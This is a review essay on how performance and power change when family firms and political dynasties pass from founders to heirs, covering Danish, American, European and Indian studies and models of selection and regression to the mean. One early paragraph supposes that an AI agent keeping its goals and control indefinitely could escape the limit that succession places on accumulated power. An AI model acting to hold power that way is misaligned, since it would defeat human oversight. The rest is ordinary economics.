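# Founders and heirs: performance and power after succession in family firms and political dynasties

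## Founders, heirs and professional managers: what the studies compare

Succession is the transfer of control over an organisation from one leader to the next. In family firms and political dynasties, the new leader is often a relative of the old one. Since at least the 1980s, economists have tried to measure the effects, chiefly what an organisation loses when control passes from its founder to a relative. Its performance might suffer, with lower profits in a company or poorer public services in a constituency. The family itself might also lose some of its wealth or its hold on office with each generation. One loss can occur without the other, since a family may keep a company or a parliamentary seat for decades while running it badly.

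The question also bears on artificial intelligence. The power a person can build up is limited partly because they eventually retire or die and someone else has to take over. An AI agent that kept its goals, knowledge and control indefinitely would never need a successor, so it might not share this limit. The strength of that argument depends on how much power is lost when one person succeeds another.

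### Who counts as an heir

A founder is the person who built a firm, or the first member of a family to hold a political office. An heir is a successor related by blood, marriage or adoption to the founder, the previous leader or the controlling owner. A professional CEO is a chief executive with no family tie to the owners, whether promoted from within the firm or hired from outside. A hand-off is a transfer of control from one leader to the next. An old firm has usually had several, and only the first transferred control from the founder.

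Researchers define family successors in slightly different ways. In *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, the economist Francisco Pérez-González (2006) studied 335 changes of CEO at listed American companies and classed the new CEO as family if he or she was related to the departing CEO, the founder or a large shareholder. He counted 122 family successions. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, used Denmark's civil register to reconstruct CEOs' family trees and counted only relatives of the departing CEO. The difference matters when a family appoints a "placeholder", an outside manager who runs the firm between two family CEOs, a practice described in Girotti's (2025) research review, *Succession in Family Firms*. A founder's daughter who takes over from a placeholder is a family successor under Pérez-González's definition but not under the Danish study's.

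Also, in both samples the person leaving may be a founder, a founder's grandson or a hired manager, so neither sample is limited to founders' departures.

### How common family control is

Family control is the norm among private firms. In *The Prevalence of Private Family Firms in Europe*, Ortiz (2025) examined 2.1 million private firms in 24 countries and found that a family or individual owned at least half the equity in 74% of them. In 58% of all the firms, someone with the controlling family's surname was also a director or executive. Family control ranged from 37% of firms in Malta to 94% in Romania. These figures include entrepreneurs who still own and run the firms they founded, so they don't measure how many firms have passed to heirs.

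*Corporate Control Across the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2019) traced who controlled 42,700 listed firms in 127 countries. Families controlled 17.5% of listed firms in the average country, or about twice that if firms with unidentified private owners are included. The share depends heavily on the ownership threshold. According to Université Paris Dauphine-PSL's *Family Businesses Around the World* (2024), 34% of listed French companies are family firms if the family must own half the capital, and 61% are if a tenth is enough. For the United States, Pérez-González cites earlier counts in which 35% of Standard & Poor's 500 companies had family ownership, with an average holding of only 18% of the shares.

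Hardly any of these counts separate firms that founders still control from firms that have changed hands. One exception is *A giant succession wave is coming for family businesses*, which counts only family firms that have gone through at least one generational handover and in which the family still holds at least 20% of the shares or votes. Such firms make up nearly a quarter of large listed businesses worldwide, with one in 16 in America and one in three in Asia. In Denmark, Bennedsen and colleagues found that relatives took over in 1,776 of 5,334 successions (a third), and that about half of those relatives were the departing CEO's children. Many more hand-offs are due. Girotti reports that 23% of majority business owners in the United States are 65 or older.

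Legislatures vary at least as much. In India, the Association for Democratic Reforms' *Analysis of Sitting MPs, MLAs and MLCs in India* (2025) traced 21% of 5,203 sitting legislators to political families, including 47% of the women and 18% of the men. In the Lok Sabha, the lower house of the national parliament, the share was 31%. In *Like Father, Like Son?* (2019), the economist Siddharth George counted only MPs who were children of former MPs and found that they made up 10%.

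The Philippines has one of the highest shares of dynastic politicians of any country. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) found that members of dynasties won 212 of the 254 district seats in the lower house (*Most district representatives still from political dynasties clans control multiple districts*, 2025). Another 64 seats go to party lists, which the framers of the 1987 constitution intended as a counterweight to the political families, but PCIJ found that the families hold half of those too (*Dynasties contractors capture party list seats*, 2026). The party-list count includes anyone who had a first cousin or closer relative in elected office at the same time, so two cousins who enter politics together both count as dynasts, even if neither inherited a position.

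By contrast, the share of legislators from political dynasties has fallen in several older democracies. *Historical Patterns in Political Dynasties* reports that it fell in the US House of Representatives from more than 15% in the early decades to 6–8% in the 1900s, and in the British House of Commons from more than 30% in the late nineteenth century to under 10% recently. Ireland and Japan are exceptions.

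### Three comparisons that people run together

When a founder retires and her son takes over, an economist could judge his performance by comparing the firm with firms that founders still run, with firms where a professional CEO took over, or with the same firm a few years earlier. These comparisons can give different results.

Some studies compare heirs with founders to find out what is lost in succession. Pérez-González summarises one by Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit, who found that founding families added to a company's market value only while the founder was active in it, and that value suffered under descendants. But the two groups of firms differ in much besides who runs them. Founder-led firms tend to be younger, and a firm has to survive a long time before an heir can run it.

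Comparing the performance of heirs and professional CEOs avoids some of this, because every firm in the comparison has changed leaders.

The remaining option is to compare the same organisation before and after a succession. Girotti describes an Italian study in which Marco Cucculelli and Giacinto Micucci compared profitability in the three years before a founder stepped down with the three years after. Profitability fell when management stayed in the family. This comes close to measuring what a firm loses when an heir replaces its founder. But the firm also ages and its market changes over those years, and if the founder left after unusually good years, profitability would fall anyway.

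In the Danish data, the size and source of the penalty for heirs depend on how profitability is compared. Bennedsen and colleagues measured each firm's profitability against its industry average. Firms that passed to relatives showed no significant change after the succession, while firms that passed to unrelated CEOs improved by 1.3 percentage points. The change at the heirs' firms was about 1.4 points worse, mostly because the other firms improved. The heirs' firms had started out 1.6 points more profitable, so by subtraction the two groups ended up almost level, and a comparison of only the years after succession would have shown almost no penalty for heirs. If one uses raw profits instead of industry-adjusted ones, most of the difference between the two groups' changes comes from a decline at the heirs' firms.

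The strongest causal studies compare heirs with professional CEOs or, in politics, with unrelated politicians, because chance sometimes determines who takes over but much less often whether the founder leaves. Even when done well, these studies do not directly measure the drop from founder to heir, because any damage the old leader's departure does to both groups cancels out. Suppose, hypothetically, that profitability drops by three points whenever a founder leaves, and by four more if a relative takes over. A study would find heirs four points behind professionals, although the fall from founder to heir is seven. If professionals instead improved on the founder by four points and heirs only matched her, the study would find the same four-point gap, even though there was no fall from founder to heir.

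### How the studies measure performance

Studies of companies usually measure performance by operating return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax divided by the book value of the firm's assets. The Danish firms that passed to relatives had average assets of about $1.4 million and an average return of 7.4%; a firm with those figures would make roughly $104,000 a year. Interest is not deducted, so two firms that differ only in how much they have borrowed have the same return. But a family that takes money out of the business for its own use will report a lower return even if the business is just as sound. Bennedsen and colleagues checked for this by separately examining larger firms and firms with formal boards, where such diversion is presumably harder, and the heirs still lagged.

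Studies of listed companies also use Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the value of its assets. Pérez-González uses a similar measure, the ratio of market value to book value. These ratios are useful because they reflect investors' expectations as well as current earnings, but those expectations can form long before a succession. If investors have known for ten years that the son will get the job, the share price may hardly move when he does. Pérez-González reports that operating returns fell 14% at firms with family CEOs relative to the others, which is a proportion of the return, not 14 percentage points. Expressed as a proportion, the Danish gap of 1.4 points is about 22% of the average return.

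Constituencies don't earn profits, so researchers measure political performance partly by what residents have. George measured public goods in Indian villages and household possessions, such as whether a family lived in a brick house or owned a refrigerator, a mobile phone or a vehicle. He also used voters' assessments of their representatives. Vote totals would be a poor substitute because heirs inherit political capital, such as a known name or a loyal network, which wins votes without improving government.

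### Three ways to get at cause

The Danish gap of 1.4 points is a difference-in-differences estimate. The researchers took the change in profitability at firms that passed to relatives and subtracted the change at firms that passed to unrelated CEOs. Comparing each firm with itself removes the effect of fixed features, such as an old brand, and the subtraction removes the effect of shocks that hit both groups alike. The method does not remove the effect of how families choose successors. A family may well call in an outsider when the business is in trouble, and firms in trouble often recover whoever runs them. Matching firms on their earlier profitability deals with part of this problem, and the Danish gap remained after matching, but matching cannot account for prospects that only the family could see.

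Because families choose who succeeds, Bennedsen and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a chance factor that affects the choice of successor but should not otherwise affect performance. Theirs was the sex of the departing CEO's first child. A relative took over in 29.4% of cases when that child was a girl and 39% when it was a boy. The two groups of firms were alike in size, age and profitability at the time of the hand-off, as one would expect if the child's sex was random. Yet profitability afterwards fell by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points more in the firms where the first child was a boy. The child's sex changed the decision in only about one family in ten, so those families must account for the whole difference. Dividing 0.8 by 0.096 gives a loss of around eight points for each heir appointed because the first child was a boy. The researchers' headline estimate is more conservative,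 at least four points.

That estimate applies only to families that would pick a relative if their eldest child were a boy and an outsider if the child were a girl. It excludes families that would pick a relative either way. If those families' heirs are better prepared, the typical heir does less harm than the estimate implies, though Bennedsen and colleagues found no significant difference in education or previous jobs between the two groups of heirs.

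Regression discontinuity compares cases just either side of a cut-off, such as the line between winning and losing an election. George applied it to close Indian races in which a relative of a former officeholder and a candidate without such ties finished first and second. Seats that heirs narrowly won should be much like seats they narrowly lost, so later differences plausibly come from who held office. After a term, villages where the heir had narrowly won had fewer household assets and poorer public goods. However, an heir who barely wins despite a famous name may be an unusually weak politician. George therefore used swings in each party's overall popularity to estimate the effect of a more typical heir, and found that such heirs did much better than the marginal ones but still worse than politicians from outside the dynasties.

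Economists have three main explanations for why heirs might do worse. The selection explanation is that a family chooses from a few relatives instead of a wide market, and that the children of exceptional people tend to be closer to average. The motivation explanation is that someone who inherits a fortune or a loyal electorate has less reason to work hard. The tacit-knowledge explanation is that founders can't fully write down or pass on their skill, judgement and relationships, so some of these are lost when they leave. Comparing heirs with professional CEOs is a poor test of this last explanation, because the professionals lack the founder's knowledge too. If both lack the same amount, the loss doesn't affect the gap between their performance. Professionals may lack more of it, since, as Girotti notes, a child could find it easier to learn the business from a parent.

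## Theories of why an heir might do worse

The selection explanation combines two effects. A founder's children tend to be closer to average in ability than the founder, however many there are. The family also has few candidates to choose from, which would matter even if ability did not run in families. Simple statistics give a rough size for each effect.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose that managerial ability follows a bell curve and that a founder is 2.5 standard deviations above average, roughly the top one in 160. Suppose also that the correlation between a parent's ability and a child's is 0.4. A child's expected distance from the average is then 0.4 times the parent's, so the founder's child is expected to be 1.0 standard deviation above average. If the same rule applies to later generations, the expected figure is 0.4 for the grandchild and 0.16 for the great-grandchild.

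The drop in managerial ability is 1.5 standard deviations at the first hand-off, 0.6 at the second and 0.24 at the third. Each drop is 40% of the one before, so the total can never exceed 2.5, the founder's original lead, at which point the family's managers are of average ability. The firm still has a problem if its rivals keep finding managers as good as the founder, because the gap between those managers and the heirs keeps widening, though more slowly each time, from 1.5 to 2.1 to 2.34.

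Individual heirs vary widely around these averages. Among children of equally able parents, ability has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92, so they differ from one another almost as much as strangers do. About 5% of the children of such founders would be at least as able as the founder, and about 14% would be below the population average.

The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption taken from research on IQ. Caselli and Gennaioli (2003), in *Dynastic Management*, used it in an economic model because a review of 111 studies had put the average correlation between parents' and children's IQ at 0.42. They thought families might pass on managerial talent in a similar way to IQ, though they did not treat the two as the same. *The effect of cash transfer programs on educational mobility* cites similar correlations between fathers and sons, 0.35 in Sweden and 0.38 in Norway. But *Cognitive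 performance from childhood to old age and intergenerational correlations* reports only 0.14 to 0.24 for overall cognitive performance in three generations of Finnish families. With a correlation of 0.2, the founder's child would have an expected ability of 0.5, and the first drop would be 2.0 instead of 1.5.

Predicting a grandchild's success by multiplying by 0.4 twice is even less reliable than predicting a child's by multiplying once. The economist Jan Stuhler calls this the iterated regression fallacy. *Multigenerational Inequality* (Stuhler 2025) explains that researchers usually observe outcomes such as income, which depend partly on advantages that parents pass on and partly on luck, which they don't pass on. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's underlying advantages and their success, and λ the correlation between a parent's advantages and a child's. In Stuhler's simplest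 model, the correlation between a parent's success and a child's is ρ²λ, and the correlation between a grandparent's and a grandchild's is ρ²λ². If ρ is 0.8 and λ is 0.625, the parent-child correlation is 0.4, as in the example, but the grandparent-grandchild correlation is 0.25 rather than 0.4², or 0.16.

So if the founder's 2.5 measures her success, her grandchild's expected success is about 0.63 rather than 0.4, and the second drop is smaller than the simple calculation implies. The studies Stuhler reviews mostly put λ between 0.6 and 0.7, so these values are reasonable. He also notes that much of the extra persistence disappears once researchers account for both parents. A founder who marries someone equally able will, on average, have abler children than one who marries at random.

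### The founder's luck

In the same model, almost any successor to a successful founder will look worse, because people study founders whose firms did well, which takes luck as well as ability. With ρ at 0.8, a founder whose success is 2.5 standard deviations above average has an expected ability 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.0, standard deviations above average. That ability accounts for 0.8 × 2.0, or 1.6, of her success, and luck accounts for the other 0.9.

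The founder's child has an expected ability of 0.625 × 2.0, or 1.25, which is worth 1.0 in success. Only 0.6 of the total drop of 1.5 comes from the heir being less able. The other 0.9 comes from the founder's good luck, which the heir can't be expected to repeat. A professional CEO as able as the founder would also score 0.9 below her on average, as would the founder herself if she had to start again.

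A founder's good luck makes her heir look worse only if the luck ends. An heir who inherits the lease on a shop in a newly fashionable street keeps the benefit, while one who takes over after three years of freak demand does not. Studies of succession therefore need to allow for unusually good years. Pérez-González sorted listed firms into tenths by their performance in the year before a succession, then compared each firm in his sample with the others in its tenth, since those should drift back towards the average at much the same pace. This method accounts for luck that shows up in recent profits, but it can't do much to correct for a founder's reputation for genius, which may rest on a single good decision decades earlier.

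### Choosing from a small pool

To isolate the small-pool effect, leave heredity out and suppose that a firm picks its next CEO from people drawn at random. With one candidate, the expected ability is 0, the population average. With two candidates, the firm can take the better one. For the best of n candidates to have ability x, one of them must be at x and the other n − 1 below it. Any of the n could be the best, so the expected ability of the best is

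n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x, Φ is the share of people below x, and the integral runs over all possible abilities. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula and points out that the expected gap between the best and worst candidates is exactly twice this figure, because the curve is symmetrical. Halving the gaps that Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates gives the following values.

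| Candidates | Expected ability of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

When a firm chooses its leader from two people instead of 100, the expected ability of the person chosen is almost two standard deviations lower. Going from two candidates to ten raises expected ability about as much as going from ten to 100.

In the earlier example, a founder's children have an average ability of 1.0. If their abilities are otherwise unrelated, the better of two has an expected ability of about 1.5, roughly the same as the best of ten people chosen at random. But siblings also resemble each other for reasons besides the founder, such as having the same other parent. If the correlation between their abilities is 0.5, roughly what Swedish researchers found for brothers' IQs, the better of two has an expected ability of 1.4.

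These figures assume that the family picks the abler child. Pérez-González quotes the investor Warren Buffett, who compared hereditary management to choosing the 2020 Olympic team from the eldest sons of the 2000 gold medallists. If only the eldest is eligible, the expected ability falls back to 1.0. Some families behave a little like this, since the sex of the first child affected who took over in the Danish study.

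The number of candidates outside the family is hard to estimate. Professional candidates have already competed for promotion over a career, so they should be well above average. But most firms don't search very widely. In Pérez-González's sample, 173 of the 213 unrelated successors (81%) had been at the firm for at least a year before getting the top job, so the alternative to a founder's daughter may be one of half a dozen senior managers.

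Poor information about outsiders also narrows the gap. The firm can expect 2.51 from the best of 100 only if it can observe ability perfectly. If its assessments are imperfect, the candidate it rates highest is often the one it has overrated most, and that candidate's expected ability is 2.51 multiplied by the correlation between assessed and true ability. With a correlation of 0.5 this is 1.25, below the 1.4 that a family could expect from the better of two children if the parents knew exactly how able each one was. The outsider has the higher expected ability once the correlation exceeds about 0.56. Parents can also misjudge their own children, which would lower this threshold.

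A founder's grandchildren have a lower expected ability than her children, but there are often more of them to choose from. If we take the simple figure of 0.4 for the average grandchild and ignore the resemblance between siblings and cousins, the best of five grandchildren has an expected ability of about 1.5. A family that chooses on merit could therefore be about as well managed in the third generation as in the second, despite regression to the mean.

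### Why a founder might appoint a weaker manager

An owner would usually make more money with a better manager, so if professionals are better than heirs, it is puzzling that so many families don't hire them. *Family Firms* (Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer, 2003) attributes the founder's decision to the risk that a hired manager will take the firm's money for himself. Its model assumes that the professional is better than the heir, so it can't be used as evidence that heirs perform badly.

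The founder in the model owns the whole firm, and no suitable outsider can afford to buy it. She can appoint her heir or a professional, and she can sell as many shares as she likes. A professional would bring in more revenue, but he could also divert some of it, for example through an inflated salary or contracts with companies he owns. The law limits how much he can take. The founder can reduce the amount further by monitoring him, but this takes time and money, so she will do it only if she keeps a large enough stake. If the heir takes over, the founder also gets what the economists call the "amenity potential" of family control, such as the pleasure of seeing her child run the company that bears their name.

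Suppose the firm would earn 100 under a professional and 70 under the heir. The professional could earn 10 elsewhere. The founder values having the heir succeed her at 5, so keeping the firm in the family is worth 75 to her.

If the law stops the professional from diverting more than 10, the money he takes replaces his salary. The founder sells all her shares to investors for 90, much more than the 75 she would get by appointing the heir. If he could divert 30, then with a plausible monitoring cost she would keep 40% of the shares, spend 4 on monitoring him and end up with 86, so she would still hire him. If he could divert 50, monitoring would cost 16 and leave her with 74, so she would appoint the heir.

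The model predicts dispersed shareholders and professional managers in countries where the law protects investors well, professional managers supervised by a family with a large stake where protection is moderate, and family managers where it is poor. In support, Burkart and colleagues cite a survey of the largest firms in 27 wealthy economies. In countries with good shareholder protection, 34% of these firms were widely held, compared with 16% in the others. This is only a correlation, and countries with strong shareholder protection differ from the rest in many other ways.

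Within a country, the choice of successor also depends on the amenity potential and the heir's ability. In the example, a founder who valued family control at more than 20 would never hire a professional, however good the law. Burkart and colleagues suggest this is why families hold on to American newspapers and sports teams. An heir who would earn less than 20 would never get the job, even if the law gave no protection.

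A founder may therefore be acting sensibly when she appoints an heir who earns 30% less than a professional would. The model also implies that founders should tolerate weaker heirs where the law is weaker. In the example, an heir would have to earn at least 81 to get the job if a professional could divert 30, but only 69 if the professional could divert 50. The model is less helpful for a country like Denmark, where courts work well and relatives still take over in a third of successions. Amenity potential would have to be the main explanation there.

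### From weak heirs to national productivity

Caselli and Gennaioli model a whole economy in which firms pass from parent to child. About 10% of people in the model are talented managers, and the rest are not. If the correlation between parent and child talent is 0.4, the child of a talented owner has a 46% chance of being talented. The chance is 24% for a grandchild and 16% for a great-grandchild. As before, the advantage shrinks with each generation, so here the chance falls toward 10%.

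An untalented heir would do better to sell the firm to a talented outsider. But the outsider needs to borrow to run it at a worthwhile scale, and lenders are reluctant to lend if the courts won't enforce repayment. Hiring a manager doesn't solve the problem, because courts that fail to enforce debts also fail to stop managers from stealing profits. So where contract enforcement is poor, untalented heirs stay in charge.

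The economists simulated an economy of 5,000 people over 30 generations, with different levels of legal enforcement. When courts could seize at least half of a defaulter's resources, every untalented heir sold the family firm. They report that productivity was 40% lower with the worst enforcement than with the best. The real gap between countries near the bottom and top of the productivity ranking is about 70%, so on this calculation hereditary management could account for more than half of it.

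That estimate looks too high, even under the model's own assumptions. The model assumes that a talented manager is 1.33 times as productive as an untalented one with the same capital and workers. An economy run entirely by untalented managers should then be three-quarters as productive as the best economy, so the gap could be at most 25%, a little over a third of the actual gap. The assumed difference in talent is based on an early estimate by Pérez-González that returns fell by 20% after family successions. His published figure is 14%, which would make the effect on national productivity even smaller.

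In the simulations, the loss also shrinks when talent is more heritable, because talented owners then tend to leave their money and firms to talented children. Untalented heirs sell quickly wherever enforcement is good, so the model cannot explain why heirs would do worse in a rich country. Caselli and Gennaioli attribute family management in such countries partly to a sense of identity, which resembles the amenity potential in Burkart and colleagues' model.

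### The case for heirs

There are also good reasons to expect heirs to do better than professionals. One school of thought sees them as stewards who look after the firm because its success matters to them personally. Bennedsen and colleagues accept that theory alone does not settle whether heirs do better or worse, because family CEOs may get more satisfaction from the firm's success, know things about it that are hard for an outsider to learn, and have the trust of staff, customers and lenders.

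Heirs may also have longer horizons. In Pérez-González's American sample, the average family CEO took over at 43 and the average unrelated CEO at 51. If both retired at 65, the heir would serve about 22 years and the professional 14. The heirs also owned an average of 11.2% of the firm before taking over, compared with 2.2% for the professionals. A CEO with a longer tenure ahead and a larger stake has more reason to approve a factory that will take 15 years to pay for itself. Employees may be more willing to accept lower pay in return for a promise of secure jobs, since the person making the promise will probably still be there to keep it. An heir who ruined the firm would have to face the rest of the family, and that prospect could make him work harder than a bonus would.

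Growing up around the business might offset some regression to the mean. Caselli and Gennaioli note that if heirs absorb knowledge of the firm from their parents, the effective parent-child correlation would be higher than for IQ. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the child of the founder in the earlier example would be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The family name may also be an asset, if customers associate it with quality or officials associate it with political connections. Burkart and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because it implies that family-controlled firms should be worth more than similar firms run by professionals, which they think the evidence contradicts.

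Some facts that seem to favor heirs may also explain why an heir might do worse. Pérez-González takes the heirs' youth as a sign that families held them to a lower standard. A large shareholding gives a CEO a reason to do well, but it makes him hard to dismiss. Family loyalty can also hurt the firm if a founder can't dismiss an incompetent son without falling out with much of the family.

The Danish data offer a partial test. If heirs earned lower returns because they were cautious, their firms should go bankrupt less often, but Bennedsen and colleagues found no sign of this. Among the less profitable firms, those with family CEOs were more likely to fail. If heirs were giving up profits now for growth later, one might expect them to invest more than other CEOs, but they did not invest significantly more. The study covers little more than a decade, however, so it would miss the gains from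 investments that take 15 or 20 years to pay off.

### What each explanation predicts

Most of these theories are compatible with a performance gap between heirs and professionals. They differ more in where they predict a gap and whether they predict it will last.

- If the founder's luck has run out, performance should fall under any successor, and fall furthest after the best years. Heirs and professionals who take over from equally lucky founders should do equally well.

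- If heirs do worse because ability regresses to the mean, the biggest drop should come when the founder leaves, with smaller ones in later generations. Pérez-González also argues that the college an heir attended should predict the firm's results, while a professional's should not, because the professional has had to prove himself since. This can't separate ability from motivation, as a lazy student may end up at the same college as an untalented one.

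- The small-pool effect should be weaker in large families, and in those that choose on merit instead of by birth order. It should also be weaker where a family adopts an able manager or marries one into the family, as Burkart and colleagues say happened at Bombardier in Canada and Matsushita in Japan. Poor selection should cost most in businesses where a CEO's skill matters most.

- The Carnegie conjecture, that inherited wealth weakens the will to work, implies that the size of the inheritance matters. Of two equally able heirs, the one who inherits more should work less, even if neither ever runs the firm.

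- Lost tacit knowledge should hurt outsiders more than heirs or long-serving insiders. A sudden death should do more damage than a retirement with a long handover. Each leader builds up new knowledge that the next one lacks, so unlike the loss from regression to the mean, this one need not shrink over the generations.

- If founders appoint heirs for fear of being robbed by a professional, better legal protection should lead more of them to hire outsiders. The heirs who still get the job should then be better ones, and the gap should narrow.

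- If heirs are good stewards, they should outperform professionals, at least in the long run. Their advantage should be greatest in firms that depend on slow investments or on the trust of people who have dealt with the family for years.

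## What founders add: comparisons between companies and studies of founder deaths

Most explanations for weak heirs assume that the founder was worth more to the firm than an ordinary manager. The founder premium is the amount by which founder-led firms exceed otherwise similar firms in value or profit. If founders cause the premium, a firm risks losing it at the first succession, whoever takes over. But the premium could also arise because founders tend to stay at firms that would do well anyway.

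### Founders and heirs in the Fortune 500

The best-known estimate of the premium is from Villalonga and Amit's *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?* (2005). They studied 508 companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 (a ranking of American companies by revenue) between 1994 and 2000. They counted a company as a family firm if the founder or a relative was an officer or director or owned at least 5% of the shares. At some point, 193 of the companies met this definition. The families owned 16% of the shares on average.

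Investors valued the family firms slightly more highly than the others, with an average Tobin's q of 2.17 against 1.95. Among the family firms, though, q averaged 3.12 when the founder was CEO and 1.74 when a descendant was. The table gives the differences from non-family firms.

| CEO of the family firm | Difference in Tobin's q from non-family firms |
|---|---|
| Founder | +1.16 |
| Heir of any generation | −0.23 |
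| Second-generation heir | −0.38 |
| Third-generation heir | +0.02 |
| Heir of the fourth generation or later | +0.12 |
| Professional | +0.02 |

For every $100 of assets, investors valued a founder-led company at $116 more than a non-family company, and an heir's company at $23 less. The figures for founders and for the second generation are statistically strong, but the figure for heirs as a whole is significant only at the 10% level.

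A founder did not have to be CEO to make a difference. Companies with the founder as chairman and a professional as CEO had an average q of 2.81, not significantly below the 3.12 for companies with founder-CEOs. Villalonga and Amit suggest that founders may contribute vision or scientific talent more than day-to-day management. When the founder was chairman and a descendant was CEO, the average was 1.61. This would suggest that a founder's presence can't make up for a weak heir, but the average comes from only ten yearly observations.

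Families often have more power over a company than their investment would give them, because they hold shares with extra votes or control it through a chain of other companies. These arrangements don't seem to explain the low value of heirs' companies, though they could lower a company's value if investors expect the family to enrich itself at their expense. Heirs' companies had almost the same average q with and without them, 1.75 and 1.72. Founder-led companies with such arrangements had a lower average q than those without, 2.44 against 3.42, but the gap is not statistically significant.

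Differences in industry may explain more of the heirs' discount. Family firms accounted for 92% of the observations in printing and publishing but only 14% in chemicals, which includes drug companies, and investors expect less growth from newspapers than from new medicines. When Villalonga and Amit adjusted for broad industry groups, the discount stayed about the same size. When they instead measured each company's q against the average for its own lines of business, heirs' companies no longer differed significantly from non-family ones, but the premium for founders without extra voting power was still 1.15. The evidence for a founder premium is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an heirs' discount.

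### The recovery in the third generation

The discount for heirs comes entirely from the second generation. The positive contribution to value that Villalonga and Amit report for the third generation is relative to the second. Its q is 0.40 higher, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Third-generation firms have about the same q as non-family firms.

Even that pattern is hard to explain if heirs do worse because ability regresses to the mean, unless having more grandchildren to choose from offsets the regression. But the same pattern could appear because the best firms survive, even if no heir is better than the last.

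A company appears in the third-generation group only if it is still independent, is still among the largest in the country, and has a family that can still get one of its members appointed CEO. A son who runs his mother's company badly may have to sell it, or the board may replace him with an outsider. Suppose half of second-generation companies are level with non-family firms and the other half are 0.76 below, which gives the observed average of −0.38. If every company in the weaker half is sold or hires an outsider before the grandchildren are old enough to take over, the third-generation companies will be level with non-family firms on average. The grandchildren will then seem to have improved performance, even though no company has improved.

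Villalonga and Amit's data cannot show whether this happened. They compared different companies over the same seven years instead of following the same companies from the second generation to the third. The third-generation companies were also founded in an earlier period and may differ for that reason. A proper test would follow every family firm from its founding, including the ones that failed or were sold.

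Survivorship bias also makes founders look better, probably more than it does any other group. A company run by its founder can be in the Fortune 500 only if it grew from nothing to that size within one working life. The comparison is least favorable to second-generation heirs, who take over companies that have just done exceptionally well, before failures and sales have removed the heirs who can't cope from the sample.

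### Heirs in Europe

The European evidence is more favorable to heirs. In *The Effect of Family Control on Firm Value and Performance*, Barontini and Caprio (2005) studied 675 large listed companies in 11 countries of continental Europe between 1999 and 2001. Their test of family control was stricter than the American study's. The family had to be the largest shareholder, with either a majority of the votes or more than twice as many as the next shareholder. Nearly half the companies, 314, met this test.

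Companies whose founder was still alive had a q 12.3% higher than non-family firms, and their return on assets was higher by 28% of the sample average. Companies controlled by descendants had a q 2.4% higher than non-family firms and a return higher by 12% of the average, but neither difference was statistically significant. Companies with a descendant as CEO also did not differ significantly from non-family firms. Companies where descendants served only as non-executive directors had significantly higher returns than non-family firms. This advantage disappeared when no family member was on the board.

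David Sraer and David Thesmar (2007), in *Performance and Behavior of Family Firms*, studied about 1,000 companies listed on the French stock market and found that family firms outperformed those with dispersed shareholders, even when a descendant of the founder was in charge. Companies run by heirs paid lower wages to similar workers but protected them better from industry downturns, which fits the idea that employees accept lower pay in return for secure jobs.

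These studies contradict the American one less than they seem to. Barontini and Caprio also found that investors valued founders' companies significantly more than descendants' companies. The studies disagree about how descendants' companies compare with non-family firms, which are a different group in Europe. Only 17% of the companies in the European sample had dispersed shareholders. Many of the other non-family firms had a bank, another financial institution or the state as their largest shareholder. An heir may match the average manager of a state-controlled company without matching the professional CEO of an American non-family firm. Barontini and Caprio accept that their result could mean either that family control works better in Europe or that the alternatives work worse.

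The size of the founder premium also varies. The American gap of 1.16 is about 59% of the value of a non-family company, compared with 12.3% in Europe. Part of the difference comes from method, because the European estimate adjusts for size, debt, sales growth, industry and country, while the American figure is close to the raw difference between the two averages. Barontini and Caprio also limited the influence of extreme share prices, which were common during the technology boom. And they counted as a founder anyone from outside the previous controlling family who had taken over a company, such as Bernard Arnault at the luxury group LVMH. These differences make the two figures a poor guide to how much more American founders add than European ones.

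### Which firms keep their founders

*Til Death Do Us Part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) points out that a founder may stay in charge because she can see that the company is about to succeed with or without her. The founder premium would then partly measure her good judgement about when to stay.

*Revisiting Family Firms* (Parise, 2024) suggests that much of the premium reflects the type of firm. Parise studied non-financial American listed companies of all sizes from 2000 to 2019. He wrote a program to search their annual statements to shareholders for family ties among directors, executives and other senior staff, which companies must disclose by law. About a third of companies reported at least one. He classed a company as family-run if it was in the top fifth for the number of ties, after adjusting for board size.

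Founder-led companies were typical growth firms, for which investors pay a high price because they expect future profits. Their q was 0.22 higher than that of other companies of similar size and debt in the same sector, but their return on assets was 2.1 percentage points lower, and they spent more on research. Family-run companies had a q 0.16 lower, but their return on assets was 4.4 points higher and they paid larger dividends. Founders were common in pharmaceuticals and computing, while relatives were common in textiles and food. When Parise compared companies of the same age and industry, most of these differences shrank greatly.

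Founders look much better than their relatives on q but much worse on profits. Neither measure alone is a safe guide to how well they run companies, because both also depend on the type of business. Accountants deduct most research spending from profit immediately, so a company developing a new drug looks unprofitable even if the drug will later make a fortune. Investors put a low price on a sound textile company because they don't expect it to grow, whoever runs it.

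Parise also argues that samples of very large companies exaggerate founders' ability, because a company has to be unusually successful to get that big while its founder is alive. His premium of 0.22 is less than a fifth of the 1.16 in the Fortune 500, though he covered different years and adjusted for more factors. He acknowledges that his results are correlations. Founders might steer companies towards growth, or they might find it easier to keep their jobs at companies that are growing. His family-run companies are also a poor guide to heirs, because most of the relatives are not CEOs and many of the families own too few shares to pass on control. He does not dispute that firms do worse when a descendant becomes CEO.

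Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*, tried to separate the founder's effect on a company from the company's effect on whether the founder stays. They studied 321 Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1999, of which 50 had a founder as CEO at some point. They used two instrumental variables, the number of people who founded the company and the share of them who had died. A dead founder can't be CEO, so the share who had died strongly affects who is in charge. The method assumes that this share has no other effect on performance among companies of the same age and size.

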